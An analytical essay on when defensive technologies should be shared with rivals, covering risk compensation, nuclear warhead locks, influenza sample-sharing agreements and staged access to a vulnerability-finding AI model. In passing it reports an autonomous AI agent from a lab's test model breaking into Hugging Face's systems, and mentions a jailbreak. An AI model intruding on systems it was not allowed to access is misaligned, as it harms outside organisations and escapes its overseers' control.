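Suppose adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute for the AI (λ = 2), defenders need two years (λ = 0.5), and the AI is equally useful to both (*q* = 1). After one year, release adds 0.14 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders', because the adversaries would probably have found a substitute by then. If the AI is five times as useful to the adversaries, release adds 0.68 to their capability, slightly more than it adds to the defenders'. So a holder has to estimate both how soon a rival would catch up and what the rival would do with the capability.

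If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a defense does not reduce that state's capability. Withholding can still be right, but only if it prevents enough misuse by less capable attackers, or enough irreversible harm, to make up for what defenders lose.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, and permanent restriction was the best policy in 18 percent of them. That share is not a probability, and it ranged from 8 to 32 percent when the inputs varied over narrower or wider ranges. The ranking of policies depended at least as much on the assumed benefits of wider access as on how quickly adversaries find a substitute, which nobody has yet measured. The model also leaves out part of the third premise, because no state in it becomes bolder or more suspicious in response to what another state receives.

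A holder can rarely withhold a defense from a rival alone. If Microsoft patches Windows for American users, users in China can soon get a copy. To keep the patch from China's government, Microsoft would have to keep it from nearly everyone, including the American hospitals it most wants to protect. Defenses that run on the holder's own computers, such as a method for supervising military AI, are easier to keep secret from a rival.

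### Whether a safer rival takes more risks

A rival may also use a technology more once it is safer, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Whether it makes sharing a mistake depends on what the rival would have done without the shared defense.

Suppose a leading state has a safeguard for military AI, and its rival can deploy either a cautious system or a powerful one. The cautious system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the powerful system has a 10 percent chance. The safeguard would cut the powerful system's risk to 4 percent and leave the cautious system's unchanged. Each state loses 100 points in a disaster, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 1 point for each state. The leader also loses 3 points of strategic advantage if the rival deploys the powerful system.

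| | Powerful system is worth 10 points to the rival | Powerful system is worth 5 points to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds the safeguard | Rival compares 10 − 10 = 0 with −2 and deploys the powerful system. Leader loses 10 + 3 = 13. | Rival compares 5 − 10 = −5 with −2 and stays cautious. Leader loses 2. |
| Leader shares the safeguard | Rival compares 10 − 4 = 6 with −2 and deploys the powerful system. Leader loses 4 + 3 = 7. | Rival compares 5 − 4 = 1 with −2 and deploys the powerful system. Leader loses 4 + 3 = 7. |

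In the first column, the rival deploys the powerful system whatever the leader does, so sharing cuts the leader's expected loss from 13 points to 7. Only the system's value to the rival differs in the second column, but there sharing raises the leader's expected loss from 2 points to 7. With these figures, sharing helps if the system is worth more than 8 points to the rival and hurts if it is worth between 2 and 8. Below 2 points, the rival stays cautious whether or not the leader shares.

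*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found the same effect in a fuller model, where both states choose and keep learning. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits may learn enough to win without risk, but its rival may act first. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's utility by its enmity toward the winner, a number between 0 and 1.

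In one of their examples, one state begins ahead, enmity is 0.3, and a weaker version that a state understands well carries a 5 percent risk. If deploying the strongest available version carries a 25 percent risk, both states wait at first, and the overall chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 percent. If better safety technology lowers the 25 percent to 15, both states deploy their strongest versions immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 16 percent. Even lowering the risk of the strongest version to 6 percent would leave the overall chance at about 6 percent, still above the original 4 percent.

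With enmity at 0.6, the same improvement helps. Both states deploy their strongest versions even at a 25 percent risk, so lowering the risk to 15 percent cuts the overall chance of disaster from about 27 percent to about 16 percent. Safety technology is therefore more likely to help bitter enemies than mild rivals, because bitter enemies would deploy their strongest versions anyway. This is a problem for the strategic argument, since governments are most inclined to withhold from bitter enemies.

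The model is also a reason to doubt that keeping a rival behind is always safer. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level can be careful. But when enmity is high, a state that is somewhat behind and still has a decent chance of winning may gamble on a technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before its rival causes a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially. This advice fits weapons and military AI, where safety concerns hold a state back from deployment, better than it fits ordinary defenses. A government with well-patched hospitals might be a little bolder in a cyber conflict, but it is unlikely that vulnerable hospital software had been restraining it.

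A leader can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because the leader can stop sharing if the other state breaks its promise. When the prize for winning is large, the pact works only for certain sizes of gap between the two states. In the second column of the example above, such a deal could make sharing worthwhile if the rival agreed to stay with the cautious system and the leader could check that it did.

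### What an unprotected rival costs the holder

The fourth premise is weakest when harm crosses borders. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world because organizations everywhere ran Windows. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and an outbreak could have spread to any country. A defense that prevents such an event at its source also protects the holder, often more cheaply than a defense at home.

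AI accidents at one company have already affected others. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commey recounts that OpenAI's investigation found the main cause was an internal research model OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. If another company had known a better way to contain such tests, it could have protected Hugging Face only by sharing it with OpenAI.

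Hugging Face also benefited from a model developed in a rival country. Commercial models refused to analyze the records of the attack because the records contained real attack commands. The response team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

Supporters of withholding can answer that many accidents harm only the country where they happen. Stafford and colleagues mention that more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents in the United States during the Second World War, as the US military quickly adopted new aircraft. Those crashes did no harm to Germany or Japan. In the example above, if only one disaster in ten affected the leader, sharing with the determined rival would save the leader 0.6 points instead of 6, and even a small loss of advantage could outweigh that benefit.

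But that answer is based only on harm to the holder. A safeguard that keeps a rival's hospitals running protects patients who have no part in the rivalry. The four premises leave out this reason to share, which applies to anyone who gives those patients' lives some weight.

Another objection is that if a government forces companies or allies to share every defense, each may wait for someone else to pay for the next one. Drugmakers raise a similar objection when governments ask them to share vaccine technology.

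Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to develop. If it saves its developer $15 million in accidents, the developer will build it even if every competitor gets a free copy. If it saves only $8 million, but being the only company with it brings in another $5 million of business, the developer will build it only if it doesn't have to share. Forced sharing would leave everyone without the safeguard. The risk that forced sharing discourages development is therefore serious for defenses that pay off mainly through exclusivity, but slight for defenses a company needs anyway.

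Even in the second case, secrecy is only one way to reward the developer. Competitors or a government could pay it a little over $2 million, which would cover the gap between the cost and the $8 million saving. The company's own preference is also a poor guide to what society needs. Commey notes that a laboratory earning money from restricted access may restrict more than is good for others. It may also release too much if openness wins it customers while other people are harmed by misuse.

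### Locks on nuclear warheads

Nuclear history offers a test of these arguments. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without a secret code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries would gain from fewer unauthorized launches, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about American weapons.

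The second and fourth premises were false in this case. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful and, if anything, slows its use. Leaving Soviet weapons unprotected also risked an unauthorized launch that could have destroyed American cities. It is uncertain how much the American information changed Soviet practice, because Moscow had its own reasons to keep tight control of its weapons.

The United States was more guarded with Pakistan, although Pakistan was a partner. After September 11, 2001, Washington began a secret program to help secure Pakistan's arsenal, and by 2007 it had spent almost $100 million, according to The New York Times. But it decided that legal restrictions prevented it from sharing PALs. Modern PALs are also built into the warhead, so experts can't easily help another country install them without learning or revealing how a weapon works. Some Pakistanis feared that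 American technology would contain a hidden "kill switch". Sharing PALs could also have led to risk compensation, because a government that trusts its locks may be more willing to move warheads out of secure storage in a crisis.

The United States has similar fears about its own systems. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The US military would therefore be very unlikely to install a Chinese safeguard that it couldn't take apart, however good it was. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification systems in the open and paying outsiders to look for backdoors. Doing the same for a shared safeguard would partly address this worry, but it wouldn't work for one whose details have to stay secret.

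RAND also concludes from the PAL case that experts who have already worked with their counterparts can make later cooperation possible. The United States and China have some contacts to build on. Since 2017, China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

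Contacts of this kind are easy to lose. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-China engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met on July 28 and 29, 2026, at a nuclear security training center near Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier. Their talks were unofficial and about nuclear security rather than AI, but they show that specialists can keep talking when their governments have stopped.

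### Missile defense and the fear of attack

A defense that only one side holds can also frighten the other side. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If the other state launches all its warheads first, 100 get through, so the shield hardly makes its owner safe. But if the owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the other state's warheads on the ground, only 100 remain for retaliation, and 10 get through. An imperfect shield is therefore much more useful to a state that strikes first. The other state can't be sure that the owner's intentions are peaceful, so it may build more missiles or plan to launch them sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses partly for this reason.

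Some AI defenses could cause the same fear. A state that fixes a flaw in its own networks but keeps an exploit for everyone else's can attack without risking the same attack in return. A rival that discovered this would have good reason to suspect that the state was preparing to attack. It would have similar reason for suspicion if an AI system made one country's military networks nearly impossible to break into. A patch for medical software causes no such alarm, particularly when every country's hospitals can install it.

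Offering to share a defense can calm these fears only if the rival believes the offer. President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in 1983. He offered to share the shield with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev when they met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share equipment for dairies.

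Gorbachev had reason to doubt Reagan's promise to share a missile shield, even if Reagan was sincere. The United States would have had to keep the promise years later, under another president, just when a working shield gave it the greatest advantage. It would also have had to reveal a design that could show Soviet engineers how to get missiles past the shield. A government or company that promises to share its safety methods after it has won the AI race asks its rivals for the same trust. Its promise would be easier to believe if it had already shared the defenses it could share with little loss, such as patches and incident reports.

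## How countries trade virus samples for vaccines

Countries that share virus samples have also had to rely on promises about vaccines that did not yet exist. They hand over samples during an outbreak, and laboratories elsewhere use them to develop a vaccine, which may then be too scarce or too expensive for the countries that supplied the samples. Reciprocity is the principle that anyone who supplies information about a threat gains a claim on the defense made from it. It is partly about fairness and partly practical, since a supplier who gets nothing back may stop supplying.

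### Indonesia stops sharing bird flu samples

According to Hong's *Viral Sovereignty* (2018), Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu from July 2005 to December 2007, more than any other country, and 81 percent of the patients died. Scientists needed samples from these patients to see whether the virus was getting better at spreading between people, and companies needed them to make a matching vaccine. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything in return.

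Indonesia stopped sharing avian flu samples with the WHO late in 2006. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traced the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia gave the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries were giving away samples and then could not afford the products. It was equally worried about supply. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007), an Indonesian official put manufacturers' capacity at only 40 million doses for a world of more than six billion people, enough for at most one person in 150 to have a dose.

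Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accused Indonesia in April 2008 of holding out for royalties or other payments. An adviser to Indonesia's health minister replied in the Taipei Times (2008) that the country wanted a system to get future pandemic vaccines to developing nations, perhaps a trust that bought in bulk or charged poorer countries less.

Indonesia's legal case was mixed. Fidler thought it plausible that Indonesia had no duty to share, because no treaty governed the WHO's flu network and the international health regulations then in force did not cover influenza. Indonesia also drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets countries set terms for access to their genetic resources. Fidler found this argument much weaker, because the convention protects resources that people have conserved and cultivated, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1. New health regulations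 took effect in June 2007 and required countries to share "public health information". The United States argued that this included samples, though the regulations do not expressly require countries to share them.

Fidler's objection undermines the idea that Indonesia owned the virus, but Indonesia still deserved something in return for its samples. Its hospitals and laboratories found the patients and collected the samples, and a country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism. The way Indonesia sought that return is much harder to defend, because withholding samples weakened surveillance for a pandemic that would have reached everyone, including Indonesians. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". H5N1 never spread easily between people, so nobody found out how much harm withholding the samples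 could have done.

The tactic got governments to negotiate. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, asked the WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft new terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how the same dispute resurfaced in 2009, when a new H1N1 flu spread around the world. Wealthy countries had already ordered most of the early vaccine. Talks dragged on until May 2011, when the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework.

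### How the influenza contracts work

Under the PIP Framework, a national laboratory that finds a flu virus with pandemic potential sends a sample to the WHO's network. A public online system records each transfer. Any company, university or other body outside the network that receives a sample must sign a contract with the WHO, and the shipment includes a notice of this requirement. The WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists three categories of signatories: makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs, makers of other products such as test kits, and everyone else, mostly research institutions.

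The model contract that the WHO put to the Assembly in 2011 lets a vaccine or antiviral maker choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
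- license it free of royalties, either to those manufacturers or to the WHO

The WHO can negotiate the two vaccine shares within a range of 5 to 20 percent. A company can fulfill its contract without donating any doses, for instance by reserving vaccine at an affordable price and licensing its technology. Test-kit makers choose one commitment from a similar list, and universities only have to consider contributing. Recipients may normally share samples only with others who have signed a contract, and disputes that the parties can't settle go to binding arbitration.

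The contract applies to "real time" production, which matters more than the exact percentage. If a company makes 20 million doses a week and has promised to donate 10 percent, the WHO gets two million in the first week. Without that condition, the company could fill richer customers' orders first and deliver the WHO's share months later, when the worst of the pandemic might be over.

Manufacturers that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, whether or not there is a pandemic, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. Most of the money helps countries with weak laboratories and surveillance prepare for pandemics. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total so far at $350 million, with support for 86 countries. WHO has secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production and has signed more than 100 contracts, most of them with research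 institutions.

In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat* (2026), Anne Huvos called the framework the only functioning global system of its kind. Its payments and sample tracking do work. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so no manufacturer has yet had to deliver vaccine under the framework while its own government demanded every dose.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

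The PIP Framework covers only influenza, so it did not help when Covid-19 arrived. According to The Peninsula, developing countries feared that they would again hand over pathogens and then go without the resulting vaccines. In May 2025 the Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which would extend the exchange to other diseases through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system.

The text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025) sets a higher share of production than the flu contracts do. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least 10 percent of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the share at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these products according to health risk and need, so a country would not have to supply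 a sample to receive vaccine.

| | PIP Framework | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Flu viruses that could cause a pandemic | "Pathogens with pandemic potential", a term still under negotiation |
| Vaccine share | Usually 10%, donated or at affordable prices, if the maker chooses a vaccine option | Target of 20%, with at least 10% donated |
| Yearly payment | $28 million from manufacturers together | Planned, with details left to the annex |
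| Status in late 2026 | More than 100 contracts signed | Not in force |

These percentages have no effect yet because governments haven't agreed on the annex that will contain the system's details. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to do so. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data and to give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Both proposals include binding contracts and would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its genetic sequence.

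The sharpest dispute is over when a user has to commit to sharing benefits. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would impose enforceable obligations on users as soon as they get access. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that such rules could slow early research, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system. Contracts were still the main demand of almost every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks, as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026).

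After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The Agreement does not yet legally bind any country, because it needs 60 ratifications after the annex is complete. The most important country likely to stay out is the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026 and is home to several of the largest vaccine makers. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government would not have promised to let them export the doses. Eleven countries, including Russia, Italy and Poland, abstained when a committee of the Assembly voted on the Agreement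 in 2025.

### How much leverage a sample gives

Countries can bargain with a sample only while they are its sole source. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes how Brazil's rules on biological material held up access to Zika samples in 2016, and how negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico and US researchers could collect their own. A genetic sequence is even harder to control, since anyone who has it can copy it.

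James Love of the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International bases his argument in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) on this weakness. He expects manufacturers to find other sources, and doubts that anyone can reliably trace which sample or sequence led to which product. He wants governments to require manufacturers to provide a share for others when they authorize or buy a vaccine, a step no manufacturer can avoid. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the country's region in November, answered the argument about other sources by saying that "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access.

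Love's proposal would work even against a manufacturer that got its sequence from elsewhere, and it would hinder researchers less. But the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those with the largest markets. They would have to use that power to help people in other countries, and in 2021 they mostly used it for their own populations.

### What governments did with scarce vaccines

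Governments began reserving Covid-19 vaccines long before any were ready. By mid-November 2020, high-income countries, with about 14 percent of the world's population, had reserved just over half of the doses that manufacturers had promised in advance. They had a serious reason to order several vaccines, since they were paying for factories and trials before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and a country that backed only one might have ended up with none. When several succeeded, these orders gave the same countries priority for more than one vaccine.

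The United States kept almost all American-made doses in the country in early 2021 through its purchase contracts and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. President Biden promised to share any surplus once Americans had been taken care of. The country also held doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which its regulators had not authorized. It lent about four million of these to Mexico and Canada in March and promised in April to share up to 60 million. The United States later donated more vaccine than any other country, but many of the people those doses might have saved had already caught the virus by then.

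On January 30, 2021, the European Union began requiring companies to get permission to export vaccines, after AstraZeneca warned that it would deliver far fewer doses than the EU expected. In March, Italy blocked about 250,000 doses bound for Australia. European officials argued they were enforcing contracts and finding out where doses were going, and they approved nearly every other request.

India's restrictions did more damage to poor countries. The Serum Institute of India was the main early supplier to COVAX, the international program for sharing Covid-19 vaccines. India had sent about 66 million doses abroad when infections surged at home. It held back nearly all exports from late March 2021, and shipments to COVAX resumed only in November. In May, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that the program would be 190 million doses short by the end of June. India had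 a strong reason to keep the doses, with more than 400,000 new cases on some days in May. But COVAX's contract with the manufacturer made no difference once the government stopped the shipments.

Researchers at the University of Warwick estimated that distributing vaccines by need could have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. A team at Imperial College London estimated that roughly 600,000 deaths could have been prevented if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its people that year. Neither estimate isolates the effect of export limits or advance orders. Poor countries also lacked freezers, clinics and staff, and some people refused the vaccine.

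Something similar happened with mpox, a disease related to smallpox. When it spread through Europe and North America in 2022, the United States and other wealthy countries used smallpox vaccine they had bought in case of an attack, and ordered more. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mpox had circulated for decades, had reported more than 500 deaths in 2024 by mid-August. It received its first large shipment of vaccine, about 99,000 doses from the EU, on September 5. Africa's public health agency had said the continent needed 10 million.

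Governments that kept their doses could point out that they still needed protection from smallpox, and that Congo's regulator approved the vaccine only in June 2024. Critics could reply that officials had two years to arrange approval, donations and money. The death toll doesn't measure the harm from stockpiling, since many of the dead were children and regulators had authorized the vaccine only for adults.

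The Pandemic Agreement would have changed little of this conduct. It recognizes the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary", which the EU could say its permits were. India's halt was also temporary, though it lasted about eight months. The Agreement says that countries should avoid stockpiles that "unnecessarily exceed" their expected domestic needs, but only during a pandemic emergency. Mpox was a lower-grade international emergency, so the rule would not have applied. A committee reviewing compliance would have to be "non-punitive" and could only make recommendations.

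### What carries over to AI defenses

The strongest excuse for withholding vaccines is scarcity, which rarely applies to software. In April 2021 India could say that each dose it exported would leave an Indian without one, whereas Microsoft could share its Windows XP patch without leaving anyone else short. A promise to share 20 percent therefore makes no sense for a patch or a filter, which the holder can give to everyone. The important questions are whether everyone gets it on the same day and whether a clinic without technicians gets help installing it. Some resources for AI defense are scarce, such as the computing power and expert time needed to search a hospital's systems for flaws, and a company could reserve a share of those.

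A government also can't easily take back a software patch that a hospital abroad has already installed. It can, however, order a company to cut off foreign users of an AI system that runs on the company's own computers, much as India stopped vaccine shipments. A copy on the user's own machine is therefore a better guarantee than a contract for access if the defense has to keep working during a crisis between governments.

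Reciprocity itself applies less well to AI. A vaccine maker needs the virus, or at least its sequence, and somebody has to collect it. An AI company can often build a safeguard from records of how people use its own model, without help from the hospitals it will protect. The hospitals then have nothing to bargain with, even though they need the defense just as much.

The nearest equivalent of a virus sample is probably an incident report, an account of an attack or accident involving AI. AI companies need these reports most when the evidence is on someone else's machines. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could examine the model that caused the incident, but Hugging Face had the server records of what the agent did. So hospitals might promise to report incidents in exchange for guaranteed access to the safeguards AI companies build from the reports.

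The promise would have to cover all safeguards, because tracing one to a particular report would be even harder than tracing a vaccine to a sample. A filter may draw on thousands of reports as well as the company's own tests. Both sides would also have to sign before an incident, as they do under the PIP Framework. Suppose 500 hospitals suffer a total of ten attacks a year. Reporting an attack costs the victim $50,000 in staff time and legal advice, and each report leads to a safeguard that saves every hospital using it $1,000. After an attack, the victim would lose $49,000 by reporting, so it has good reason to stay silent. Before an attack, each hospital has a 2 percent chance of being hit that year, so it expects to spend only $1,000 a year on reporting. If all 500 sign, each gets ten safeguards a year, worth $10,000.

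But the exchange gives hospitals a reason to join only if those that stay out don't get the safeguards. Suppose 200 small hospitals stay out because they have nobody to investigate an attack. The other 300 would report about six attacks a year, and the small hospitals would lose $1.2 million because they lacked safeguards that cost almost nothing to copy. If the AI companies gave the safeguards to everyone and paid each victim $50,000 for its report, they would spend $500,000 a year. All ten attacks would then be reported, which would save the hospitals $5 million.

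These figures are invented, and payments could attract trivial or false reports that someone would have to screen out. The figures still suggest that AI companies should copy the PIP Framework's yearly payment before copying its exchange of samples for products. The payment supports the laboratories that detect new viruses without making anyone's protection depend on what they supply.

An exchange would also give hospitals a reason to copy Indonesia's tactic and hold back reports to get better terms, which would leave others open to the same attack. The law could require victims to report, as the EU already requires software makers to do when attackers are exploiting their products. But hospitals would then lose what little bargaining power they had, so a law that requires them to report should also guarantee them the safeguard.

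## Giving defensive AI to some users before others

An AI company can give a patch to every hospital at once, but an AI model that finds software flaws could help criminals as much as it helps the companies that write hospital software. With staged access, selected defenders get the model first and use it to find and patch flaws in their own products. Attackers who later get a similar model then have fewer flaws to exploit.

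How much early access helps depends on how fast defenders can make repairs. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in a hospital's software, the makers fix 10 a month, and attackers get a comparable model after six months. By then 40 flaws remain. If the makers fixed 17 a month, none would. The AI company can help with repairs, but it can't do much to lengthen the six months, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by about that long.

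### The proposal for differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out a general scheme in May 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* uses the term "differential access" for deciding who can use AI with strong hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It describes three approaches:

- Promote access: if the abilities carry little risk, the developer makes the model widely available and helps defenders adopt it.
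- Manage access: if the risk is moderate, the developer controls who can use the model and gives some defenders priority.
- Deny by default: if the risk is high, only a few selected defenders get the model.

The developer chooses between them by considering what the model can do, how securely a defender could use it, and how many other people depend on that defender. The maintainer of a code library found in thousands of products should therefore get access before a small business, because the maintainer's repairs protect everyone who uses those products. Organizations without access can still benefit. In one of the proposal's examples, the model's owner runs simulated attacks on other organizations' systems and tells them what it found, so a water utility could learn its weak points without using the model.

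*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026), written by two researchers who had worked on the proposal, compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. It recommends that governments use that time to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can run, and send engineers to install them.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The largest test of staged access so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and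 to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

Partners could use Mythos for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

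In early June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Later that month, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by barring foreign nationals from using the company's strongest models, and Anthropic suspended access. After the government lifted the restriction, Anthropic restored access for a group of US organizations.

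In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers without direct access to Mythos could have it scan their code and suggest patches through a product called Claude Security. Customers see the findings but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This is safer than giving them direct access, but it protects less against misuse when the code is open source. Anyone can copy an open-source program, so an attacker with a business account could submit the copy and receive a list of its flaws unless Anthropic noticed.

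Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the original Glasswing members are moving to this system. The newest version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price announced in April.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

By May 22, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75.

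The table covers flaws of every severity. The May and November figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Garrity (2026) analyzed the August figures on behalf of the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
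| Known to be patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the flaws they knew about in November. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. It also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms.

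Anthropic is also holding back flaws that it has not yet reported to anyone. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic is not keeping these flaws for use in attacks, but until the maintainers hear of them, users are no safer than if an intelligence agency had kept them secret. Others are finding some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

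### How good the findings are

The number of flaws a model reports is a poor measure of how much safer users become. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his colleagues judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

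However, curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so people had already removed many of the easier bugs before Mythos searched the code. By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

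Mythos also seems to overrate the danger of the flaws it finds. Garrity reported that, of the findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic is waiting because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It can publish more as maintainers release fixes, and in the meantime outsiders can use the ledger to check that it hasn't changed a finding.

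### Why repair became the limit

After Mythos flags a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws that Mythos found took two weeks on average to patch. Many maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

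Review probably delays a patch more than writing the code does. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, businesses used a publicly available Claude model, less capable than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. They could approve changes themselves, whereas an open-source project has to assess reports and patches from strangers. Adding reviewers may therefore help open-source projects as much as giving them a model that finds more flaws.

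Anthropic's coming 30-day deadline for serious flaws could make this problem worse. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will find the same flaws sooner, but if an overworked volunteer misses the deadline, Anthropic may publish an unpatched flaw. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and may extend a deadline when a fix is unusually complex.

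Some AI companies now pay for help with repairs. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund gives credits to organizations that help open-source projects patch flaws and automate their security work. In June, OpenAI took a more direct approach with *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which security engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. More than 30 projects have joined, including curl.

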